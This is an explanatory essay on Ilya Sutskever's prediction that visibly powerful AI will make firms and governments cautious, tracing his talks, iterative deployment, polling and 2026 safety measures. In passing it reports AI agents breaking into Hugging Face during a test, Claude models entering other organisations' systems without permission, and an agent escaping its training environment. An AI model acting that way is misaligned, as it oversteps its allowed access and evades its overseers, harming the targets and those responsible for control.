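# Sutskever's prediction that visibly powerful AI will make companies and governments cautious

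## What Sutskever predicted

Ilya Sutskever is a machine-learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In April 2023 he was its chief scientist, and Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023) introduced him as one of the architects of the GPT models behind ChatGPT. He left in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. SSI's one stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than people in nearly every field.

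Since 2023 Sutskever has argued that stronger AI will make people more careful with it. He expects that once people experience what it can do, AI companies will take safety far more seriously, governments will want to act, and rivals will start helping one another. The argument depends on the sense of AI's strength that people get from seeing or using it rather than from reading an argument about it, here called "felt power".

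He offers this as an answer to an old worry about competition. If a company is careful but its competitors are not, it may achieve little except losing its lead. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous therefore needs a reason to expect the other companies to be careful too.

### The TED talk of 2023

Sutskever gave his reason for the prediction in a TED talk. TED recorded it on 17 October 2023, according to a description that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*. The Singju Post has a transcript under the same title.

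Sutskever began by describing AI as "digital brains inside large computers". He said these were still far less smart than biological brains, and that anyone who talked to a chatbot soon ran into strange gaps. He thought the gaps were temporary and that computers would one day match human intelligence and then pass it. He called such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that people can teach to do anything a person can do.

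To give a sense of scale, Sutskever imagined an AGI doctor that knew all of the medical literature, had billions of hours of clinical experience and cost almost nothing to consult. He said it would make present-day healthcare look like sixteenth-century dentistry. He also said that every good use of AGI would have a harmful counterpart. AGI could work on the next generation of AGI, so progress might speed up as it did in the Industrial Revolution, but over a shorter time. He added that a very powerful AGI might "want to go rogue".

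OpenAI was briefing governments and doing technical research to prevent that last outcome. Sutskever acknowledged that this was not enough, because a huge number of labs were trying to build the same thing. Even if OpenAI did everything right, he asked, "what about the rest of the companies and the rest of the world?"

His answer was a "force" that he thought many in the audience had missed. A year earlier, he said, people had talked about AI differently, but since then they had found out what it was like to talk to a computer and be understood. (He did not name ChatGPT here, but he almost certainly meant it. OpenAI had released it in November 2022.) Only a few enthusiasts had believed that computers would outgrow human intelligence, and now everyone was thinking about it. He expected each new generation of AI to have a similar effect, showing more people how dramatic AGI would be and "how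 much trepidation is appropriate". People would then begin to act "in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest". Competing companies would share technical information to make their AI safe. He added, more tentatively, that governments might do the same.

Sutskever did not explain why self-interest would lead to collaboration. Presumably he meant that an AI that escapes control would harm its builder along with everyone else, so each company benefits when its rival's AI is safe. This reasoning is sensible for dangers that everyone shares, but it applies less to the profits and influence that only the winner of a race collects. He did not discuss how a company would weigh those gains against the shared dangers.

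Sutskever gave two examples. One was the Frontier Model Forum, through which the leading AI companies had started to work together on safety. It already existed when he spoke, so it showed that some cooperation was possible, but not that the companies were cooperating because they had felt AI's power. The other was a promise by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Sutskever said OpenAI had promised that if AI came very close to AGI and another company was far ahead, OpenAI would "help them out, join them, in a sense", instead of competing. He said the promise had been on OpenAI's website for five years.

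He was paraphrasing OpenAI's 2018 Charter but left out a condition. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival that comes close to AGI first, provided that the rival is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

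The condition makes a large difference. Suppose that the company in the lead is reckless. On Sutskever's telling OpenAI would help it. Under the Charter OpenAI owes it nothing and can go on racing, and the text names no outside judge of whether a rival is safety-conscious enough. So the promise would keep OpenAI from pressing a careful leader into cutting corners, which is worth something, but it does not touch the careless companies that prompted his question in the first place. (In one respect the Charter goes further than he did: the rival need not be *far* ahead.)

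The Charter's promise also came too early to show that seeing powerful AI leads companies to cooperate. OpenAI wrote the Charter more than four years before ChatGPT, when AI had very little visible power, and its founders were responding to an AGI they imagined. The promise's later history, however, is some evidence about whether cooperative intentions last once AI is powerful.

OpenAI relied on the clause for a time. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it alongside the cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. On 26 April 2026, chief executive Sam Altman published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, written for Euronews, Desmarais (2026) compared the new statement with the 2018 text and found no mention of stepping aside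 for anyone. Instead, she found an expectation that OpenAI will work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as guided by five core principles, beginning with democratization and empowerment.

OpenAI's rewritten principles leave out the promise but don't repeal it, and the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the promise still binds the company. It has most likely stopped guiding what OpenAI does, since a company that meant to keep such a demanding commitment would have had good reason to restate it when rewriting its principles.

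### The interview of 2025

Sutskever, by then head of SSI, returned to the argument in November 2025 in a long conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the full transcript as *Ilya Sutskever*.

The conversation opened with how little people were feeling the effects of AI. Patel found it strange that investing 1% of GDP in AI seemed so normal. Sutskever answered that people "get used to things pretty fast", and that all they saw was news of some company announcing an incomprehensible sum of money. Patel suspected that the average person would notice little difference even when AI progress became explosive. Sutskever disagreed, saying that strong economic forces would spread AI through the economy and that people would feel the effects very strongly.

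Sutskever thought this caution was held back partly by the models' unreliability. They did well on hard tests but had much less economic effect than their scores would suggest. He described a user asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that one out, it apologises again and brings back the first. He thought even people who work on AI were underrating what was coming, because "the AI doesn't feel powerful because of its mistakes".

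He thought they did not "feel the AGI", his phrase for grasping the power of future AI as something real instead of merely agreeing with a claim about it. He compared this to imagining being old and frail. People can talk about old age and try to picture it, but then they return to a present in which they are not old. He thought many of the difficulties around AGI came from this failure of imagination, because "the whole problem is the power". He had also come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and was less committed than before to SSI's plan to release nothing until it had built a superintelligence.

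Sutskever made clear that he was making predictions. He said that at some point AI will start to feel powerful to the people who build it. When it does, there will be "a big change in the way all AI companies approach safety", and they will become "much more paranoid". He also predicted that fierce competitors will collaborate on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, its closest rival, had already run safety tests on each other's models, which he called "a first small step". He said he had predicted this collaboration in a talk about three years earlier. (His TED talk was only two years old, so he may have been approximating or referring to another talk.) He also expected governments and the public to want to do something as AI becomes more visibly powerful.

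He also expected companies to converge on a strategy for alignment, the task of making an AI's aims fit what people want. He thought everyone would come to see that the companies need "some way to talk to each other", and that the first real superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or do some combination of these. He himself favored care for sentient life. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this would be an odd way to keep humans in control, and Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He thought capping the power of the strongest systems, perhaps through an agreement, would help a great deal, but he did not know how to do it.

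Sutskever still expected companies to compete by copying each other's advances, pushing prices down and settling into different niches. He also expected economies to grow faster in countries with friendlier rules for AI. That prediction is in tension with the rest of his argument, since faster growth would give every government a motive to be less cautious than its neighbours.

He hedged a lot. "We'll see if I'm right," he said of the prediction about paranoia. He said each gain in capability would change how people do things, but he could not "spell out what that is exactly". When Patel asked how long it would take to build an AI that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman, he answered "5 to 20" years, or between 2030 and 2045. He expected the methods then in use to go some distance and then "peter out".

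The largest change from the 2023 TED talk to the 2025 interview concerns whether people already feel AI's power. In the talk, Sutskever said that talking to a chatbot had already changed people's thinking. By 2025 he held that AI did not yet feel powerful even to its own builders, so the main effect was still to come. This makes the later version harder to refute, because anything that had failed to happen since 2023 could be attributed to AI's mistakes. The later version is also more specific about companies. In the talk he went almost directly from trepidation to collaboration, whereas in the interview he described a separate stage in which each company becomes more afraid of what it is building. He also became more certain that governments would respond, but less specific about how. In 2023 he said they might collaborate, and in 2025 he said they would have a "desire" to act. He did not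 repeat the idea of joining a rival that is ahead.

### His remarks in 2026

Sutskever has said little on the subject since. In May 2026 he testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, but The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports him discussing Altman's conduct, which he called "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. SSI has said almost as little, though Globes reported in August, in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), that the company had raised $7 billion and might soon present its first product.

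One short post by Sutskever does bear on the prediction. In February 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it wanted guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's "red lines" and that he mostly trusted Anthropic as a company, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Sutskever praised both companies on X. He wrote that much harder situations of this kind lay ahead, and that it would be critical for leaders to rise to them and "for fierce competitors to put their differences aside". The Verge quoted the post in an item that techyes copied in *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*.

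The solidarity he praised did not last long. The government blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Altman admitted the "optics don't look good". A few days later, Fortune (2026) asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could realistically expect from two companies whose leaders got on so badly.

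The episode is only indirect evidence about the prediction, because the companies were responding to pressure from a customer, and no new display of AI's strength had prompted that pressure. The wording of the post is more informative. In 2023 and 2025 Sutskever said that rivals *would* cooperate, but in the post he wrote that it would be *critical* for them to do so, which leaves open the possibility that they won't.

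### The four links and what they predict

Sutskever's argument has four steps: people see powerful AI, they feel its power, companies and governments grow cautious, and their caution leads them to cooperate. Each step depends on the one before it, and each can fail even if the earlier ones hold. People may see powerful AI and get used to it, as Sutskever said they do. They may feel its power and be more excited than afraid. Or a company may become paranoid but direct much of its paranoia at competitors, and so guard its secrets more closely.

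The 2025 version yields five predictions that one can check against events:

- AI comes to feel powerful to the people who build it, and ordinary people feel its effects through the economy.
- *All* the frontier companies, meaning those that build the most capable models of their time, become much more cautious about safety. A single large company that carries on as before, although its own staff find AI powerful, would count against this.
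- Fierce competitors collaborate on safety well beyond the first small step of 2025.
- Governments and the public want to do something about AI. This is a low bar, which opinion polls alone could clear. Binding laws would be much stronger evidence.
- Companies converge on similar aims for the first superintelligence and find a way to talk to each other about it.

Sutskever gave a date for AI that learns like a person, but not for the change in behaviour, which depends on when AI starts to feel powerful. If a company acts recklessly, a defender of the prediction can therefore always reply that its staff do not feel AI's power yet. A fair test has to establish whether people feel that power using evidence other than how cautiously they act, such as what researchers say about the systems they work with, or whether those systems still bring back an earlier bug when someone asks them to fix a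 new one.

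## Releasing AI in steps so that people see its power

Sutskever's argument first requires that people see powerful AI and feel its power. Both depend on what AI companies choose to release. OpenAI and most of its rivals practise iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger AI systems so that society can see, test and adjust to each one. Defenders of this approach give three reasons for it, only one of which is Sutskever's.

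### Repair, adaptation and persuasion

The repair argument is that people who use a system find failures its makers missed, and the makers then fix them. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the 2025 interview with Sutskever, Patel said he could not think of another field of engineering in which the product became safer mostly because people thought hard about safety. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux, a widely used operating system, are harder to find. He attributed these improvements to people noticing failures in use and correcting them, and saw no reason why AGI should be different.

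AI might differ from planes in at least one way. After a plane crash, investigators can study the wreck and improve the next plane. If an AI escapes its makers' control, they may not get the chance to correct it. The argument for releasing AI and fixing its faults as they appear is therefore strongest for systems too weak to do irreversible harm, and it weakens as AI gets stronger.

The adaptation argument is that schools, employers and legislatures change slowly, so they cope better with several modest steps than with one enormous one. The benefit depends as much on the time between releases as on the releases themselves. A company that released a much stronger model every month would be deploying iteratively but would give people little time to adapt.

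Sutskever's own reason for releasing AI in steps is that seeing AI persuades people more than reading about it. When Patel began to say that releasing AI helps to communicate the idea of it, Sutskever cut in, "Communicate the AI, not the idea." He asked Patel to imagine an essay about what AI will do, which a reader finds interesting before moving on. He said that watching an AI do those things is "incomparable".

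These arguments can conflict. A chatbot full of mistakes is useful for repair because there is a lot to find, but on Sutskever's account it is bad for persuasion because the mistakes stop AI from feeling powerful. Persuasion also succeeds only if people become uneasy enough to change what they do, whereas adaptation succeeds when they are at ease with AI.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI traces iterative deployment to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text, so at first it released only a smaller version. In *Our principles*, Altman called this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but said it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI has also called the decision "outsized caution" that came from imagining AGI as a sudden breakthrough.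 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, replied that the staged release of GPT-2 already was iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed it given what people knew at the time.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, makes all three arguments but gives them very unequal space. OpenAI makes the repair argument when it proposes learning from less powerful systems to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". The paper gives the most space to adaptation. It says a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The persuasion argument gets at most a clause, about letting people "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI.

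That clause is close to Sutskever's idea, and he was OpenAI's chief scientist when the company published it. But the experience it describes is supposed to inform people, not to frighten them, and the clause leaves open whether it will make them more careful or just more enthusiastic about AI.

*Our principles*, published three years later, relies even more on adaptation. Altman wrote that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it, which takes time because society and technology "co-evolve". He also mentioned learning from how released systems interact with the world, which repeats the repair argument. He did not claim that seeing AI makes people cautious.

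When OpenAI writes about how showing people AI might persuade them, it hopes for nearly the opposite of the caution Sutskever predicts. *AI progress and recommendations* says that demonstrating tangible benefits, such as help with health, drug development and education, "helps build a shared vision" of a world that AI improves. So OpenAI's official case for releasing models depends very little on Sutskever's argument, and the company would still have reasons to go on releasing them if he turned out to be wrong.

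The adaptation argument does imply that a company should slow down if society can't keep up. OpenAI accepts this in principle. Its *Built for broad benefit* proposes an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on safeguards before each step up in capability.

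### Safe Superintelligence's straight shot

SSI's "straight shot" plan, to release nothing before superintelligence, was almost the opposite of OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) quoted the founders' pledge not to be distracted by "product cycles". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reported that Sutskever would not build products along the way, so nobody should expect a ChatGPT competitor.

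The reason was competition. In its mission statement, Safe Superintelligence promised that its business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", so that it could "scale in peace". In the same statement, the company also committed to advancing capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them.

Sutskever still saw the appeal of the straight shot in November 2025. He told Patel that companies that sell AI have to take part in "the rat race", which forces them to make difficult trade-offs. But when Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he answered "Maybe." He said the plan might change because building superintelligence could take a long time, which would make the plan impractical, and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. Later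 in the conversation he said he had changed his mind over the past year about how much this mattered. If people cannot imagine future AI, he said, "you've got to be showing the thing." He said this change of mind "may" affect SSI's plans.

He also said that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. The superintelligence he had in mind would be like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who does not yet know every job but goes out and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. The contrast with OpenAI is still larger than this may suggest. People would get to watch the system improve, but the first system they saw would already be able to learn almost anything, so they would have had no practice with weaker ones from SSI.

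SSI has not yet acted on Sutskever's change of mind. In July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, invested in the company and agreed to supply enough hardware to increase its computing power about tenfold. The announcement by NVIDIA (2026), eight months after the interview, still describes SSI as a "straight-shot" lab and quotes Sutskever saying only that SSI has research "worthy of scaling up". SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that SSI had not yet released any notable models or research papers.

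A month later an investor, Gavin Baker, said that SSI's first model was days away. Globes added that some of the company's backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, which suggests that SSI is not completely insulated from commercial pressure. But as of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its 29 months, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The forecast gives a 5% chance that SSI will release one of these before the new year, and a 42% chance that it will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. It misdates Sutskever's interview to July 2026, so it treats his softer line as more recent than it is.

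This silence does not refute the persuasion argument, since SSI may have nothing yet that would feel powerful, and a demonstration that half worked would only repeat the problem of the recurring bug. But the silence is awkward for the argument, because the public has so far learned about SSI mainly through announcements of very large investments, the kind of news that Sutskever said people do not know what to do with.

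### Whether exposure produces concern

Surveys and experiments can at least partly test the persuasion argument. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
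| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Pew ran the December 2022 survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next eight months, concern about AI rose by 14 points, which fits the account Sutskever gave in his TED talk in autumn 2023.

The later figures fit it less well. Pew also found that 18% of adults had used ChatGPT by the summer of 2023, and 34% by early 2025. Concern jumped when few people had tried the chatbot, then stayed level while the share who had used it nearly doubled. So direct use probably didn't cause most of the jump. Some people probably saw AI's power by watching others use it. But many warnings about AI also appeared in those months, including a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the strongest models. Essays and headlines may have caused some of the concern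 that Sutskever thinks only AI itself can cause.

A series like this can show that opinion moved and roughly when, but not why or what people are worried about. Someone who fears for her job and someone who fears that AI will escape control both count as concerned, though only the second worry has much to do with Sutskever's prediction.

Gallup and Bentley University found a different trend when they asked Americans a different question, whether AI does more harm than good. In 2023, 40% thought so, but only 31% did in 2024 and again in 2025. The two polls do not contradict each other, because people can remain uneasy about AI while deciding that its harms and benefits are about equal. But Gallup's results count against the expectation that concern will grow with each generation of AI.

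In Pew's surveys, people more familiar with AI were less concerned about it. In 2023, 47% of those who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, slightly below the figure for everyone. This group had started out less worried, at 31% in December 2022, but its concern grew along with everyone else's. Having heard a lot about AI is not the same as using it, though. Specialists differed much more from the public. In Pew's 2024 survey of AI experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and only 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public who were more concerned.

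This could be because exposure to AI makes people less worried, but people who find AI exciting are also more likely to build a career on it. A comparison at a single moment can't separate the two effects. Sutskever could also reply that AI did not yet feel powerful to its builders in 2024, which is what he said a year later.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang assigned access to AI at random, which avoids the problem of people choosing for themselves whether to use it. They paid more than 400 college-educated professionals to do writing tasks from their own line of work and gave half of them access to ChatGPT. The people with access worked faster and wrote better. They also reported being both more concerned and more excited about automation.

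This experiment is the best evidence of the three that exposure itself can cause concern, which supports part of Sutskever's argument. It also shows why concern alone isn't enough, since the same experience gave people a reason to want more AI. However, it used an early ChatGPT on short tasks and measured views on automation, not on losing control of AI. A closer test of the persuasion argument would have some people read an essay about a powerful AI and others use the AI itself, then compare what rules the two groups support months later.

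### What could go wrong with showing it

Letting people see AI's power may speed up the race to build it, when the aim is to make companies and governments more cautious. Sutskever made part of this objection himself. When Patel suggested that releasing a new kind of AI would teach rivals how to build it, Sutskever answered that they would not know how, but they would know "that something different is possible, and that is information," and would then try to work it out. For example, ChatGPT made many more people think about AGI, and Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, a little over two months after ChatGPT's release.

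One reply is that secrecy doesn't stop a race either. Rivals were building powerful AI before ChatGPT, and SSI has attracted billions of dollars and much speculation without releasing anything. Another is that a company can show AI without selling it. It could demonstrate a system to officials, outside scientists or even its competitors' safety staff while staying out of commercial competition. This would still alert rivals, and a staged demonstration is easier to dismiss than a tool people have used themselves. But it answers much of the objection, which is mainly about commercial release.

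A harder problem is that people may get used to AI's power as they see it grow, and Sutskever himself has remarked on how fast people get used to things. But he was talking only about the money going into AI, so he could reply that people have got used to the headlines and that AI's effects on their own lives will be harder to ignore.

OpenAI's change of heart about GPT-2 suggests that people can also get used to the AI. In 2019 the company was nervous enough about the model to hold it back, and seven years later its chief executive considered the worry misplaced. He may well be right. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, and it is reasonable to relax when a feared harm doesn't happen. But people can also relax about a danger that just hasn't arrived yet. Pew's results after 2023 are similarly ambiguous, because concern stayed flat over two years in which models improved enormously.

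Small steps help people adapt to AI because they can absorb each one, but for the same reason, small steps may never shock people enough to persuade them. Sutskever has not said how large a step should be. If people adjust faster than AI improves, iterative deployment could be a poor way to alarm them.

The public may also not be seeing the strongest models. In 2026 these often went to a small group first or were delayed. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted to assess it, and opened it to everyone on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry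 faces pressure* (2026).

Caution caused these gaps, which is a problem for Sutskever's argument. If seeing powerful AI makes companies and governments cautious, one precaution they can take is to keep the most powerful AI out of public view. People would then stop seeing how powerful AI has become just as seeing it had started to make companies and governments cautious.

This hardly matters for the companies, because their own staff see the internal models long before anyone else does. Sutskever's prediction that builders will become paranoid still holds, and is perhaps a little easier to believe. Officials who test a model before its release also get to see it. The public doesn't, and its demand for action was supposed to be part of what moves governments. News that a company thinks its latest model is too risky to release may well worry voters, but they won't have seen the AI themselves.

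## What AI companies and governments did as AI grew stronger

AI companies see their strongest models before anyone else does, so if Sutskever is right, they should be among the first to become cautious. By the end of 2026 both companies and governments had said and done a great deal about AI safety, but some of it is much stronger evidence of caution than the rest. A *statement* is easy to make and commits nobody to anything, while a *voluntary commitment* is a promise that its maker can withdraw. A *sacrifice* gives up money, time or a competitive position, and a *binding rule* can be enforced by a court or government. A company that is really afraid of its own AI should be willing to do more than make statements.

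### Companies

AI companies had started cooperating on safety well before 2026. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and agreeing on good practice. The commitment was voluntary, and the Forum had no power over its members. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's models. This went further because each company let its main competitor look for faults and publish them. But the models they tested were already public, so neither company gave up any of its lead.

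In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). This was the first big change of the year, and it counts against Sutskever's prediction, because a company growing more afraid of its AI would be expected to tighten such a promise. He could reply that AI did not yet feel powerful enough in February.

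In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. The break-in was a warning shot, meaning an alarming but survivable AI incident that might change what people do. Anthropic has also reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

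On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later if AI got ahead of the people building it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. It was only a statement, but it is good evidence that many of the people who build AI had begun to feel its power.

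In September the heads of the companies went further. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI's threat to humanity, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. Amodei published the most detailed plan on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It has three steps:

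- Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside safety testers with employee-like access, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be among the hardest.

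Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of Amodei's plan, embedding evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. By November, within about two months of Anthropic's voluntary commitment, evaluators had begun work there, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic gave up some secrecy, but the plan lets evaluators look and report but not stop a training run.

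Amodei also gave a reason for slowing down that is not in Sutskever's argument. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that with today's models, researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. If he is right, stronger AI makes caution more useful as well as more urgent, so a company could become more careful even if its fears had not grown.

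OpenAI made the clearest sacrifice of the year in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its isolated training environment. Constantin reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They had a reason to emphasize this, because they were then arguing for shared rules that would stop careful companies from falling behind. Still, OpenAI stopped training its best models during a close race, which is roughly what Sutskever predicted.

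OpenAI also delayed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, which makes the delay look less expensive.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal is close to the cap on the strongest systems that Sutskever had wanted a year earlier, though he had not known how to create one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would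 check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Other companies have not yet agreed to anything more definite.

### Governments

The US government's most prominent response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord also covers systems far weaker than superintelligence in Sutskever's sense.

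The Accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevents them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
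4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from both the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. The outside auditor and the board committee would matter most, because they give people other than the developers a reason to look for problems.

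The government's earlier interventions over new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had a more immediate effect, keeping some products from customers at least for a time. Nothing in the Accord requires that. In October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a matter of national security.

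Sutskever suggested in 2023 that governments might cooperate as well. The United States and China took a small step toward this in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, when they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. But within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

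That remark did not end the talks. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American officials would raise AI with China around a summit in Shenzhen. He hoped to set up the warning channel and exchange methods for testing models, as 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reported. Six days later, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel can stop two governments from misreading an accident, which is very useful in a crisis, but it doesn't require either to slow AI development.

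China's government also allowed much stronger language about AI than before. In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment think tank called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is only a statement, but the party controls the journal closely, so it probably published the essay deliberately.

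California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit is costly to bring, and a court ruling could bind OpenAI in a way the Accord cannot.

Governments had passed some binding safety rules before the alarm of 2026. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The AI Act gives Sutskever's prediction some support. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, but legislators worked out much of its treatment of general-purpose AI models after ChatGPT came out. In Washington there was a bipartisan draft bill by June 2026, but in November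 Amodei was still outlining what a federal law should contain.

### Signs that the race continued

Companies kept releasing stronger models quickly. On 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The model ranked third, behind the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders had called in September for slower progress. Two days later, METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

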